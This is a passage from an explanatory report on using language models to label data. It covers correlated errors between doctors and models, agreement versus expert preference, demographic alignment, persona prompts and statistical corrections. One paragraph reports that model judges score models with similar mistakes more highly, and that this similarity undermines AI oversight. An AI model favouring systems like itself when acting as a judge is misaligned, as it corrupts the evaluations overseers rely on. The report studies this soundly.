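| Both wrong | Correlation between errors | Agreement | Share of agreed labels that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | −0.25 | 60% | 100% |
| 4% | 0 | 68% | 94% |
| 12% | 0.5 | 84% | 86% |
| 20% | 1 | 100% | 80% |

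If the errors are independent, both sources are wrong on 0.2 × 0.2 = 4% of answers and both are right on 64%, so they agree on 68%. If they make exactly the same mistakes, they always agree, and the company learns nothing new from the second source. In this table, agreed labels are less trustworthy when agreement is higher. In practice, agreement also rises when sources become more accurate, and the company can't tell from an agreement score whether the sources are more accurate or share more errors.

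Shared errors can also make a model look more accurate than it is when researchers score it against imperfect reference labels. *A Meta-Analysis of Typhoid Diagnostic Accuracy Studies* gives a hypothetical example in which a new test detects 80% of infections, but researchers score it against an older test that detects only half. If the tests miss infections independently, the new test still appears to detect 80%. If their results among infected patients have a correlation of 0.4, it appears to detect 96%, because the older test also misses many of the patients the new test misses, so researchers don't count them as infected. Similarly, a model would score too high if it overlooked the same dangerous answers as the company's doctors.

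### A blind comparison of people and models

*Agreement Is Not Quality* (Liu, Esbenshade and colleagues, 2026) tested whether an outside expert would prefer people's labels to a model's when the two differed. The study used 2,560 messages that educators had sent to an AI platform for schools. Its codebook had 72 labels, such as grading or unit planning, and a message could receive several labels or none. Three trained annotators held three rounds of practice and discussion before labelling, and all three labelled a shared set of about 285 messages. Five models also labelled the messages: Claude Opus 4.8, Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash, GPT-5.5 and the much older GPT-4o.

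The researchers measured agreement on each message with Jaccard similarity:

Jaccard similarity = number of labels in both sets / number of labels in either set

If a person chooses "grading" and "unit planning" and a model chooses "grading" and "learning standards", they share one of the three labels chosen, for a score of 0.33. Percent agreement would be useless here because two sources that chose two labels each, with none in common, would still agree that the other 68 didn't apply, which is 94% agreement.

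The average similarity was 0.52 between people and 0.30 between people and models. Most studies would take this as evidence that the models' labels were worse. Pairs of models scored between 0.37 and 0.68.

A researcher with a doctorate in education and school teaching experience, who had not taken part in the labelling, then judged 855 pairs of label sets. The two sets in each pair were for the same message and appeared in random order, without their sources. The expert could prefer either set or judge both or neither adequate. In 555 of the pairs, one set came from a person and the other from a model. The expert had a clear preference in 515 of these and chose the person's set in 265, or 51.5%. The 95% confidence interval runs from 47% to 56%, so the true preference could slightly favour either side.

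This near tie conceals large differences between the models:

| Model | Share of clear preferences won against people |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 59% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 58% |
| GPT-5.5 | 49% |
| GPT-4o | 40% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 37% |

The overall result therefore depends on which models the researchers included. Excluding GPT-4o and Claude Haiku, the other models won 171 of 310 pairs, or 55%. Liu and colleagues call the losses of these two models statistically significant, but neither would remain significant after a standard (Bonferroni) correction for testing five models.

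To rank the three people and five models on one scale, the researchers fitted a Bradley–Terry model, which gives each source a quality score:

chance that the expert prefers A to B = eᵃ / (eᵃ + eᵇ)

Here a and b are the scores of sources A and B. Claude Opus scored 0.351, the best annotator 0.288 and GPT-4o −0.524. By the formula, the expert would prefer Claude Opus to the best annotator 52% of the time and to GPT-4o 71% of the time. GPT-5.5 and Gemini ranked above the other two annotators.

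Liu and colleagues conclude that the choice of model matters more than the choice between a person and a model, because the gap between the best and worst models is 14 times the gap between the best model and the best annotator. This comparison is lopsided because the first gap covers the full range of five models, while the second covers only the two leaders. Still, a team that picked GPT-4o out of habit would probably have got worse labels than its own annotators could produce.

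### Where agreement and the expert's preference diverged

The researchers also looked at individual labels. Whenever a label appeared in only one of the two sets, they counted how often the expert preferred the set that contained it. These examples illustrate the four patterns they describe:

| Label | Jaccard similarity | Preferred when only the person used the label | Preferred when only the model used the label |
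|---|---|---|---|
| Special education plans | 0.53 (people and models) | 64% | 64% |
| English language skills | 0.48 (between people) | 30% | 61% |
| Planning an entire lesson | 0.50 (between people) | 32% | 56% |
| Inquiry and deep questions | 0.15 (people and models) | 23% | 65% |
| Tiered scaffolding | Low (people and models) | 86% | 27% |

On special education plans, people and models agreed fairly often and the expert accepted both equally, so a model could probably assign this label. On language skills and lesson planning, people agreed with each other fairly well, but the expert preferred the models' labels. On inquiry questions, agreement was low because models used the label where people didn't, and the expert usually sided with the models. But on tiered scaffolding (giving pupils different levels of support), models used the label too freely, perhaps because it depends on a purpose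 that teachers often leave unstated.

Liu and colleagues think the annotators shared too narrow a reading of labels such as language skills. That would explain why the expert accepted the models' extra labels, but not why the expert also rejected most of the labels that only people had assigned. If the annotators were being cautious, the labels they did assign should be the easiest to accept. They may have interpreted the labels differently rather than more narrowly. Or the expert, who judged whole sets of labels, may have preferred the models' sets because of other labels in them.

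The figures for single labels are also imprecise, as the researchers acknowledge. The median label was in dispute in only 18 pairs. If nine of these disputes came from people's labels and nine from models', the difference between the two percentages would have a standard error of about 24 points. Roughly a fifth of labels would then show a gap of 30 points or more by chance. The 59-point gap for tiered scaffolding is harder to attribute to chance, but the evidence is too weak to support the researchers' advice to hand 12 labels over to models.

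The design also misses most errors that people share with models. If a person and a model both assign the same wrong label, or both omit the same right one, their two sets of labels don't differ on that label. The expert could object only by calling both sets inadequate, which happened in 27 of the 855 pairs. In other pairs, the expert may often have picked the better of two flawed sets.

### One expert against three annotators

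The expert's view deserves to be taken seriously for three reasons. The expert had not joined the discussions in which the annotators agreed on a common reading, so would not have picked up any habits they formed there. Comparing two sets of labels side by side also makes it easier to notice a label that a tired annotator missed. Because the sources were hidden, the expert couldn't favour a set for coming from people or from a model.

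But those discussions also produced rules for borderline cases, and for prescriptive labels, those rules may be part of a label's meaning. The models had the written definitions but hadn't taken part in the discussions. If the expert also relied on the written definitions, the expert and the models may have agreed because they lacked the same information. A preference for answers with more labels could also have led to agreement. The three highest-ranked models averaged 1.64 to 2.10 labels per message, versus 1.52 for people, while GPT-4o gave no label to 41% of messages and ranked last.

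It is also unclear how often the expert overruled a real consensus. Agreement among the annotators is an average over the shared messages, but each blind comparison used only one annotator's labels, so the other two might have sided with the model on a given disputed message. Liu and colleagues accept that another expert might have preferred the annotators' reading, and say their study shows only that agreement and quality can diverge.

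A panel of blind verifiers would help separate mistakes from differences of opinion. If nine of ten verifiers preferred the model's use of a label, the project should probably change its guidelines. If they split five to five, the label may allow several defensible readings, as with the psychiatrists who disagreed on principle. The company could recruit equal numbers of hospital and community doctors, in line with the profession, and show them some pairs twice to check their consistency. It should also include answers on which its own doctors and the model agree, because any errors they share will be among those.

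### When several models agree

Some projects ask several models for a label and trust it if they agree. In the study by Liu and colleagues, people were much more likely to have assigned a label if several models had chosen it:

| Models that assigned the label | Share of these labels that people also assigned |
|---|---|
| Only one | 12.2% |
| Two | 22.4% |
| Three | 31.4% |
| Four | 48.5% |
| All five | 63.0% |

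A label that all five models chose matched a person's 63% of the time, almost as often as another person's label would. If two people assign equal numbers of labels and have a Jaccard similarity of 0.52, about 68% of one person's labels also appear in the other's set. But the 63% measures agreement with the same human labels whose quality the study questions. A project that kept only labels the models agreed on would also lose at least 32% of the labels that people had assigned, because no model had assigned those.

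Models can also agree with one another much more than they agree with people. Cohn, Fonteles and colleagues (2026), in *Agreement Is Not Validity*, had GPT-5.6 Terra, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Opus 5 diagnose why pupils had gone wrong in 100 excerpts from mathematics tutoring. Two researchers labelled the same excerpts and settled their disagreements without seeing the models' labels. Kappa was 0.76 to 0.78 between pairs of models, but only 0.52 to 0.60 between individual models and the final human labels. The models' majority vote was no improvement, with a kappa of 0.57 against the human labels.

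All three models were too quick to diagnose a gap in the pupil's understanding. The researchers judged that 21 excerpts contained too little information for a diagnosis, while each model classified only 9 or 10 that way. In one case, the transcript became unclear before the pupil finished a calculation, and all three models still diagnosed a gap in understanding. The researchers' kappa before discussion was 0.59, so the models may have been roughly as reliable as another person. But judged only by the agreement between models, the labels would have seemed far more reliable than that.

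Models given the same instructions can make the same errors. *NepPlural* (2026) tested how well models label the attitudes behind Nepali comments about migration. When models had to choose an attitude for each comment, they often chose one where human annotators had found none. When the models could abstain, GPT's F1 score against the human labels rose from 0.49 to 0.70 and Gemini's from 0.48 to 0.75. Adding another model with the same forced choice would not have revealed the problem.

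### How many independent votes a group of models is worth

A formula from survey research estimates how much information a group of k models provides:

effective number of votes = k / (1 + (k − 1) × average correlation between errors)

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured the correlation between the errors of nine models from seven families. The models answered 1,000 questions about whether one sentence follows from another, and the answer that most of 100 people had chosen counted as correct. The correlation averaged 0.39, so the nine models were worth about 2.2 independent votes. All nine gave the same answer to 319 questions and were wrong on 9.1% of them. If their errors had been independent, about 0.02% of these unanimous answers would have been wrong.

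Some of these errors may be defensible, because Kohli deliberately included many questions on which people disagreed. Kohli also estimates that human panels are worth 4.0 to 5.8 votes. This comparison favours people, because Kohli drew each human vote at random from the pooled answers to a question, which hid any habits that particular people share.

Stronger models share even more of their errors. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) had GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 choose the better of two chatbot answers. Each was right 91% to 93% of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so the three votes provided only as much evidence as 1.4 independent ones. The models made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent models would. If two models are each 92% accurate and their errors are this correlated, about 5% of the labels they agree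 on are wrong. The error rate would be 8% for one model alone and below 1% for agreed labels if the two models' errors were independent.

Wrong reference labels can make models appear to share more errors than they do. If 5% of the labels were wrong and every model was always right, the models would all appear to make the same errors. Hossain and colleagues found that randomly reversing some labels barely changed the correlation among ten weaker judges (five small models, each with two sets of instructions). This is weak evidence about the stronger models, because the small ones made so many errors of their own that a few wrong labels could hardly affect the correlation.

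Using models from different companies reduces shared errors less than one might hope. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the mistakes of more than 350 models. On one set of questions with four options, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with a third if they had picked at random among the wrong answers. People would probably also agree more than a third of the time, because some wrong answers are more tempting than others. Models from the same company made more similar mistakes, but so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

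Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found the same trend among 130 models after adjusting for how often accurate models agree anyway. They also found that model judges gave higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after accounting for accuracy. A company that tries to prevent self-preference by using a judge from outside its chatbot's model family may still choose one that makes similar mistakes.

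*Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* (2026) attributes models' shared errors to similarities in their training data, designs and prompts. Adding quite different models can make a group more independent, but the most independent group isn't always the most accurate. When Hossain and colleagues added five small models to six leading ones, the effective number of independent votes rose from 1.9 to 3.8, and the majority vote's accuracy rose from 90.0% to 91.5%. A majority vote of only GPT, Claude and Grok reached 93.3%.

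### Skipping human review when models agree

Researchers can save experts' time by showing them only the items on which models disagree. In *IFRS Compliance Verification*, Akasukpe, Yang and colleagues (2026) built a dataset this way. It pairs passages from companies' financial statements with requirements from the International Financial Reporting Standards (IFRS), a widely used set of accounting rules. GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, all released in 2025, labelled 20,000 pairs as complied, not complied or not applicable. All three gave the same label on 11,161 pairs, and the researchers kept those labels without human review. Junior analysts, who couldn't see the models' labels, settled 8,837 of the remaining pairs with help from two senior specialists and left two unresolved.

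The disputed pairs give some reason to worry about the unanimous ones. GPT-4.1 labelled 95.5% of the disputed pairs "not complied", while the analysts chose that label for only 15.8%. If GPT-4.1 leans the same way on the other pairs, a unanimous "not complied" often means little more than agreement between Claude and Gemini. The dataset contains 4,383 such labels. The majority of the three models matched the final human label on only 64% of the disputed pairs. The unanimous pairs are probably easier, but nobody has measured how much easier.

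Akasukpe and colleagues say that no human has validated the unanimous labels. They found that a search tool trained on those labels worked about as well as one trained on a smaller number of human labels. This suggests that many of the labels are useful for training, but it doesn't show that they are accurate enough to test another model.

Reviewing a small random sample would have told them much more. If analysts had checked 200 unanimous pairs and found 10 wrong, the estimated error rate would have been 5%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 2% to 9%. Checking them would have added only about 2% to the number of pairs they labelled. But at least two analysts should check each sampled pair, because on 161 disputed pairs that all three analysts labelled, their agreement beyond chance was only 0.39.

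The study by Nahum and colleagues had the same gap, since nobody rechecked the items where the models agreed with the original label. In *Peerify* (2026), a dataset for checking claims in peer reviews of research papers, a person settled only the cases where two models disagreed. Neither model was right in about one in ten of those cases. When both models make the same mistake, they agree, so no person checks the case.

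### Evidence from outside the labels

Sometimes later events show whether a judgement was right. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared the forecasts of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini with the outcomes of 568 questions. The models' errors correlated at 0.74 to 0.82, partly because all three faced the same unpredictable events. For example, forecasters who always say 50% will all be too low whenever the event happens. The company could try to find out whether patients who followed an answer later needed treatment, but it would rarely succeed, and a dangerous answer may happen to do no harm.

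Planted test cases are more practical because the company knows the right label in advance. In *Beyond Consensus* (2025), 14 models checked labels whose validity was known. Of the invalid labels, 26% were missed by all 14 models, and only 2% were caught by all of them. If the models' errors had been independent, only about 4% of the invalid labels would have been missed by all 14, even if each model had missed 80%.

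The company could ask a pharmacist to put one serious mistake into each of 50 safe answers, such as a dose ten times too high. If the doctors and the model each missed 20% of the mistakes independently, they would have about two misses in common. Eight in common would be far more than chance would explain. The pharmacist should include subtle mistakes as well as obvious ones, or the test will make the doctors and the model look better than they are.

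An outside adjudicator can also check real labels, preferably without seeing them first. In *JEV-as-a-Judge* (2026), the adjudicator reviewed items where at least one of two model judges disagreed with the reference labels, and a control sample where both agreed with the labels. The control sample can reveal errors that the judges share with the reference.

Adjudicators are less independent if they see the models' answers. In *Do Benchmarks Underestimate LLM Performance?* (2026), two adjudicators first worked separately, then discussed their disagreements while viewing the original labels and two models' predictions. If they still disagreed, the final label was the majority of all five labels. The models could therefore influence the labels used to score them.

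Comparing raters' reasons can reveal differences even when their labels match. In *Beyond Agreement*, Cotoranu (2026) compared how two cybersecurity experts and two models rated 71 short explanations and justified their ratings. The experts' justifications varied more in meaning than the models' did, even when the experts gave the same rating. Two doctors might both call an answer unsafe, one because of the dose and the other because it doesn't tell the patient to see a doctor. They would probably disagree about an answer with only one of these faults.

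The company could have its doctors and its model mark the sentence that makes an answer unsafe and write what is wrong with it. A specific reason is easier to check than a label alone, although even a good one doesn't prove the label is right. If a doctor and the model both mark a dose as too high, a pharmacist can look up the recommended dose.

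## Finding out whose judgments the model reproduces

A model may share more errors with hospital doctors than with community doctors. If so, adding it to a panel with too many hospital doctors would make the imbalance worse. The company can check by comparing the model's labels with each group's labels on the same answers. Comparing overall rates isn't enough, because a model that labels 11% of answers unsafe and hospital doctors who label 10% unsafe may be labeling different answers.

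### Measuring the distance between two sets of ratings

People in a group rarely all give an item the same label, so researchers compare the group's spread of labels with the probability the model calculates for each possible label before it answers. Researchers can read these probabilities directly from models they run themselves.

Occhipinti, Piergentili and Guerini (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Demographic*, give the example of a sweary Reddit comment about men who make laws about women's bodies. Four men and four women rated how offensive it was, from 1 (not at all) to 5 (very). Llama 70B, a model from Meta, rated it with no profile, then as a man and as a woman:

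| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 0% | 50% | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| Women | 50% | 0% | 25% | 0% | 25% |
| Llama, no profile | 0% | 7% | 40% | 52% | 1% |
| Llama as a man | 12% | 46% | 28% | 13% | 1% |
| Llama as a woman | 84% | 13% | 2% | 1% | 0% |

The men and the women have the same average, 2.5, so comparing averages would miss the difference between them. The earth mover's distance treats each spread as piles of earth and measures how much earth has to move, and how far, to turn one into the other. A 1 in place of a 5 therefore counts four times as much as a 4 in place of a 5. For a five-point scale, researchers take the share of ratings at or below each of the first four points and add up the differences:

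distance between men and women = |0 − 0.5| + |0.5 − 0.5| + |1 − 0.75| + |1 − 0.75| = 1

This is equivalent to moving every rating by one point. The largest possible distance is 4, so Occhipinti and colleagues convert it to a similarity score:

similarity = 1 − distance / 4 = 0.75

Without a profile, Llama's similarity is 0.76 to the men and 0.64 to the women. With the matching profile, it rises to 0.91 for the men but only to 0.67 for the women. With four people in each group, one person accounts for a quarter of the spread, so researchers need to average over many items.

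### Which groups the models matched

Occhipinti and colleagues scored 23 open-weight models, which anyone can download, against 43,402 judgments by 971 people. The people had rated the offensiveness of Reddit comments and the politeness of work emails, both from POPQUORN, and the intimacy of Twitter posts. Eleven of the models were base models, trained only to continue text. The other twelve were instruction-tuned, meaning they were trained further to follow requests, as chatbots are.

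When given no profile, all the base models and most of the instruction-tuned ones matched White annotators better than Black or Asian annotators. Among instruction-tuned models, the average gap between White and Black annotators was 0.047, equivalent to moving about a fifth of the ratings by one point. Averaged over the three tasks, every model was closest to college-educated annotators. Similarity to men and to women differed by less than 0.01. Base models were generally closest to the oldest annotators, while most instruction-tuned models were closest to the youngest.

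These averages hide differences between tasks. On offensiveness, nine of the twelve instruction-tuned models were closest to people with at most a high school education. On politeness, six were closest to Asian annotators.

The size of the gaps also depends on how many people rated each item. Five ratings usually cover several points on the scale, so almost any prediction partly matches them, while a single rating is easy to miss completely. Many items had only one Black or Asian annotator. When the researchers kept one random rating per group for each item, the base models' gaps shrank greatly and some reversed. The instruction-tuned models' gaps shrank too, but all twelve still favoured White annotators. We can therefore trust the direction of the instruction-tuned models' gap more than its size.

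### Conflicting results from other studies

Two commercial models from 2024 also matched Black annotators less well than White annotators. *Which Demographics do LLMs Default to During Annotation?* (Schäfer, Combs and colleagues, 2024) compared ratings by GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet with three people's ratings of each POPQUORN comment and email. The models' ratings were about 0.2 points further from Black annotators' ratings on offensiveness, and about 0.15 points further on politeness. Unlike Pei and Jurgens's original analysis, this one includes a term for each annotator.

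Gender made no significant difference. On offensiveness, the distance grew by about 0.01 points per year of age, or roughly 0.4 points over 40 years. On politeness, the models seemed much further from people who hadn't finished high school, but that group supplied only 76 ratings, from three or four people. Schäfer and colleagues conclude that neither model has a clear default persona.

Alipour, Sen and colleagues (2024), in *Robustness and Confounders in the Demographic Alignment of LLMs*, tested GPT-4o mini and Gemini 1.5 Flash on five datasets of offensive or hateful text. The only pattern that held in all five was a higher correlation with White annotators than with Black ones. The models' judgments were closer to women's in four datasets and to men's in the fifth.

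On POPQUORN, GPT-4o mini's correlation was 0.67 with White annotators and 0.42 with Black annotators. But, as in Pei and Jurgens's own comparison, the larger number of White annotators per comment could explain nearly all of the gap. The same study's analysis of individual labels avoids this problem. It implies that the models matched about 60% of labels overall, and matched Black annotators' labels 2 or 3 percentage points less often than White annotators' labels.

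In *Evaluating how LLM annotations represent diverse views on contentious topics*, Brown, Atreja and colleagues (2025) conclude, more reassuringly, that researchers who label data with models need not worry much about under-representing particular groups. They gave three models four tasks and found that the favoured group changed from one dataset to another, and that the largest differences were only about 5 percentage points.

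Brown and colleagues' evidence of inconsistency on race comes from one dataset, NLPositionality. The models agreed more with White annotators on both POPQUORN tasks, and the fourth dataset didn't record race. Brown and colleagues also put everyone who wasn't White into one group, which can hide a gap. On NLPositionality, Alipour and colleagues found that GPT-4o mini had a correlation of 0.66 with White annotators, 0.65 with Asian annotators and 0.41 with Black annotators.

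The two studies report different racial makeups for the NLPositionality annotators. Brown and colleagues found that 28% of those with a recorded race were White, while Alipour and colleagues report 62%. One team may have counted people and the other labels, or Brown and colleagues may have counted some people with no recorded race as non-White.

| Study | Models | White and Black annotators | Men and women |
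|---|---|---|---|
| Occhipinti and colleagues | 23 open-weight models | Closer to White annotators on average | Almost no difference |
| Schäfer and colleagues | GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Closer to White annotators on both tasks | No significant difference |
| Alipour and colleagues | GPT-4o mini, Gemini 1.5 Flash | Closer to White annotators in all five datasets | Direction varies |
| Brown and colleagues | GPT-4o mini, Gemini 1.5 Flash, Llama 3.3 70B | Not compared separately | Direction varies |

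The four studies' agreement on race is weaker evidence than it seems, because all four used POPQUORN and so partly relied on the same few dozen Black annotators. None tested a leading model from 2026. A small gap between White and Black annotators still seems likely, but the evidence for other traits is too inconsistent to support a general rule.

A small gap could still matter to the company. If its model matched community doctors 5 percentage points less often than it should, and every extra mismatch was an unsafe label it missed, the model would put the doctors' unsafe rate at 15% instead of 20%.

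### How a neutral model can seem to take sides

Suppose the company's model matches 95% of doctors' labels on clear answers and 65% on borderline ones, wherever the doctor works. If the two groups labelled different answers, the model could still seem to favour one of them:

| | Clear answers | Borderline answers | Labels the model matches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital doctors | 80% | 20% | 89% |
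| Community doctors | 40% | 60% | 77% |

The gap of 12 points comes entirely from which answers each group received, and it disappears if both groups label the same ones.

Disagreement within a group can produce a similar gap even when both groups judge the same answers. Suppose 90% of hospital doctors and 60% of community doctors would call a particular answer safe. A model that calls it safe matches 90% of one group and 60% of the other, even though no other label would match more doctors in either group.

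A fairer standard is how often a doctor's label would match that of a colleague in the same group. Two hospital doctors would give this answer the same label 82% of the time (0.9² + 0.1²), and two community doctors 52% of the time. In each group, the model matches a doctor's label 8 points more often than a colleague would, so by this standard it is no closer to one group than to the other.

Alipour and colleagues found that gender, ethnicity and the choice of dataset explained very little about whether a model matched a label (0.015 on a scale where 1 would be a perfect explanation). The figure rose to 0.213 when they added the item's difficulty, the annotator's strictness, agreement within the annotator's group and the label itself. Brown and colleagues likewise found that disagreement among annotators was by far the best predictor of a mismatch. This is partly because a model that gives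 one label can't match all the annotators when their labels differ.

The gap between White and Black annotators grew slightly after Alipour and colleagues' adjustment. But they measured agreement within a group by how far a person's label was from the group's average for that item. The adjustment therefore wrongly counted an annotator who was the only Black person to label a post as agreeing perfectly with the group.

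### Running a replacement test within each group

The AltRA-Test, which checks whether a panel's agreement drops when a model replaces one person, can account for disagreement within a group if researchers draw every panel from that group. The model then only has to agree with the others about as well as another member would. Omar and colleagues tried this on 300 chatbot conversations from DICES, with 13 overlapping groups based on age, education, gender and race.

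Four models passed when the panels came from the whole pool of raters: OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna and Terra, and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemma 3 12B. Only Gemma, the smallest of them, passed in every group. Gemini and Terra failed only among Latinx raters, and Luna failed among Latinx raters and in two other groups.

The failures were narrow, and some may be due to chance. A model with a 95% chance of passing each of 13 independent tests would pass them all only about half the time. Latinx raters also agreed with one another more than any other group did (an alpha of 0.25), and the test is stricter when raters agree more.

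The higher agreement among Latinx raters may partly reflect which raters the researchers included. Omar and colleagues used all 123 raters, including the 19 that Aroyo and colleagues had removed for poor work. According to the two papers' counts, none of the 19 was Latinx, while five or six came from each of the White, Black and Asian groups. Careless ratings lower agreement among people, which makes it easier for a model to pass.

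Gemma's clean record is also weak evidence that it represents every group. In eight of the 13 groups, alpha was below 0.2, the minimum that Omar and colleagues recommend for the test. The company would have another problem, because its panel has only four community doctors. At least three of them would have to label every test answer, and the result would still describe only those four.

### Telling a model to judge as someone else

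If a model leans towards one group, the company could try telling it to judge as a member of another. Occhipinti and colleagues tested this by adding a profile before each question, such as a line telling the model its race or age. Profiles improved the average match for five of the twelve instruction-tuned models, worsened it for five and left it unchanged for two.

A useful profile would move a model's ratings by about as much as the group really differs from the average annotator. These are some of the movements on the five-point scale:

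| Task and profile | Group's real difference from the average | Change in instruction-tuned models' ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Offensiveness, White | −0.07 | −0.10 |
| Offensiveness, Black | +0.21 | +0.32 |
| Offensiveness, woman | +0.01 | +0.16 |
| Politeness, Black | +0.11 | +0.01 |
| Politeness, Asian | −0.11 | +0.12 |

Models told to answer as a woman rated the comments as more offensive, although female annotators' ratings were almost exactly average. The Asian profile moved politeness ratings in the wrong direction. Occhipinti and colleagues conclude that profiles bring out a stereotype of the group.

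The Black profile moved offensiveness ratings in the right direction but reduced similarity to Black annotators by 0.074. The ratings rose by 0.080 on the same 0 to 1 scale, so nearly all of the movement must have been away from the annotators' ratings. Apparently the models were already rating the comments as too offensive. Their politeness ratings started too low, averaging 2.5 against people's 3.3. Profiles tended to raise these ratings and so improved the match, although only 5 of 11 moved them in the direction the group actually differed. A profile can therefore seem to work just because it raises or lowers a model's ratings overall, whichever group it describes.

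On average over the three tasks, similarity fell for the Black, Asian, woman and graduate-degree profiles and rose slightly for the White, man, college-degree and high-school ones. The gains depended on the wording, and similarity fell for all 16 groups when the researchers instead had the model state its identity in a short interview. Profiles raised similarity for ten of the eleven base models, but by only 0.014 on average, and without profiles the base models had scored 0.077 lower than the instruction-tuned ones.

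A model's ratings can also change when the added information is irrelevant. Schäfer and colleagues gave GPT-4o and Claude details such as a house number, a height and a star sign. Demographic profiles changed the ratings by about 0.2 points on average, and the irrelevant details sometimes changed them more. The researchers consider the demographic changes more systematic, but they ran each experiment only once, so some of the changes may be ordinary variation between runs. A company that tests a profile should also test an irrelevant one for comparison.

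### Can a model speak for people who are missing?

Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson (2025), in *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten identity groups*, compared four models with 3,200 people across 16 demographic identities. They found that models can misportray a group, for instance by describing it as outsiders imagine it, and flatten it by leaving out the differences among its members. They also warn that prompting a model with an identity treats that identity as if it determined what a person thinks, and they urge caution whenever participants' identities matter to the task.

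Llama's ratings of the Reddit comment look like flattening. When answering as a woman, it gave the lowest rating a probability of 84% and the highest almost none, whereas the four women's ratings included both ends of the scale and the middle. One comment proves little, but the same tendency could badly distort the company's results. Suppose that 20% of community doctors would call each of 100 answers unsafe. A model that always gives the typical community doctor's label would call all 100 safe, and asking it again would not reveal that some doctors disagree.

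The company could try using a prompt to stand in for a missing profession, but no published study seems to have compared a model told to judge as, say, a community nurse with real community nurses. The closest evidence comes from Szymanski and colleagues. When they told GPT-4 to act as an expert, its agreement with dietitians and with psychologists rose by one question in 25, which could easily be chance.

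Other research shows that giving a model a professional role changes its answers, but not that the answers match the profession's. In *The Persona Paradox* (2026), medical roles on average improved models' performance on emergency cases and worsened it on primary care, which is a problem for a company that is short of community doctors. In *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026), a model judged which of two business models was more likely to succeed. Its answers differed by 85 percentage points depending on whether it answered as the startup's founder or as an environmental activist, though real founders and activists may disagree much less.

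*Occupational Prompting Reveals Cultural Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) had models answer survey questions as an average person in a given job, such as an accountant, but didn't involve labelling. In *What Roles Do System Prompts Really Assign?* (2026), an automated judge chose which of two answers better expressed a role, such as lawyer or cashier. A human rater agreed with the judge on 38 of 49 pairs, though an answer can sound like a lawyer's without reflecting a lawyer's judgement.

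The company could run the missing test itself. It could have 15 community nurses label 100 answers, then have the model label the same answers under four prompts: as a community nurse, as a hospital doctor, with no role, and with an irrelevant detail. The nurse prompt would be worth using only if its labels matched the nurses' better than those from the other three prompts. Because the test requires labels from real nurses, the prompt could at best extend a small sample of their labels to more answers.

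## Correcting results for the model's errors and the panel's make-up

A company can estimate what share of its chatbot's answers are unsafe even when some labels are wrong, provided it has a good estimate of how much the wrong labels have changed that share. Methods exist to correct for differences between the model and the panel, and between the panel and the profession, but the two corrections require different data.

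### How small errors lead to wrong conclusions

Suppose a model labels 5,000 answers about heart drugs and 5,000 about sleeping pills, and 20% of each set are truly unsafe. The model wrongly flags 5% of the safe answers on both topics, but it catches 80% of the unsafe answers about heart drugs and only 60% of those about sleeping pills. It therefore flags 20% of the first set and 16% of the second. About 90% of its labels are right, yet a standard test would show a highly significant difference between the topics' unsafe rates, which are in fact equal. Labelling more answers would make the false result look more certain.

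*Benchmark Illusion* (2026) makes the same point about side effects of a treatment. If a model misses side effects more often in the treatment group than in the comparison group, the estimated effect of the treatment will be wrong. Because models make different errors, the estimate also depends on which model labelled the data. *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026) warns that such bias can occur no matter how accurate the labels appear. In a simulation in *Using Imperfect Surrogates for Downstream Inference* (Egami, Hinck and colleagues, 2023), labels that were 90% accurate led to 95% confidence intervals that contained the true value only 40% of the time.

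In *Large Language Model Hacking*, Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025) measured how often model labels lead to wrong conclusions in social science. They took 37 labelling tasks from published studies and had 18 models produce 13 million labels, using at least five prompts per task. They then tested 2,361 hypotheses, each comparing two groups of texts. One was that Conservative manifestos in Britain take more right-wing economic positions than Labour ones. They ran every test with the human labels and again with each set of model labels. They counted a conclusion as wrong when the model labels showed a significant difference that the human labels didn't, missed one that the human labels showed, or showed one in the opposite direction.

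The rate of wrong conclusions ranged from 31% for the best models to 50% for the smallest. GPT-4o, the best, found a difference in 26% of cases where the human labels showed none. Where the human labels did show a difference, it missed it 32% of the time and reversed it 4% of the time. The overall rate averages the false-alarm rate and the combined rate of missed and reversed differences.

Accurate labels gave only limited protection against wrong conclusions. On one task, some labels with an F1 score of 0.93 still led to wrong conclusions half the time. Agreement among human annotators didn't predict the risk. The researchers also ran the Alternative Annotator Test on five tasks, and a model that passed could still produce wrong conclusions.

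The definition of an error is strict, though. A difference that is barely significant with human labels and barely misses significance with a model's counts as an error, even when the two estimates are almost the same. In 34% to 42% of the errors, depending on the model, the two estimates were not statistically distinguishable. The models are also old, and current ones probably make fewer mistakes. But a model can still create a false difference if its mistakes are more common in one group than in another.

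Baumann and colleagues also tested human labels alone, without a model. With only 100 labels, about 10% of the tests that should have found no difference found one, compared with 30% to 40% when they mixed human labels with uncorrected model labels. That low rate is weak evidence for using human labels alone, because tests on 100 labels rarely find any difference, real or false. Random labels had an even lower rate, 8%, but missed 93% of the real differences. The researchers had also removed texts on which annotators disagreed, so their human labels were cleaner than a panel of doctors could provide. More convincingly, 1,000 human labels alone reduced the overall rate of wrong conclusions to about 20%, lower on average than with any approach that used a model.

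### Estimating the panel's result from a random sample

A small set of human labels can also measure the model's errors. Suppose the company now runs its full evaluation, with higher rates than in the earlier examples. Its model labels 10,000 answers and flags 18% as unsafe. The company draws 400 of these answers at random and sends each one to a randomly chosen member of its panel of 20. The doctors call 88 of the 400 unsafe (22%), and the model flags 68 (17%). The model falls 5 points short on the sample, so the company adds 5 points to its overall figure:

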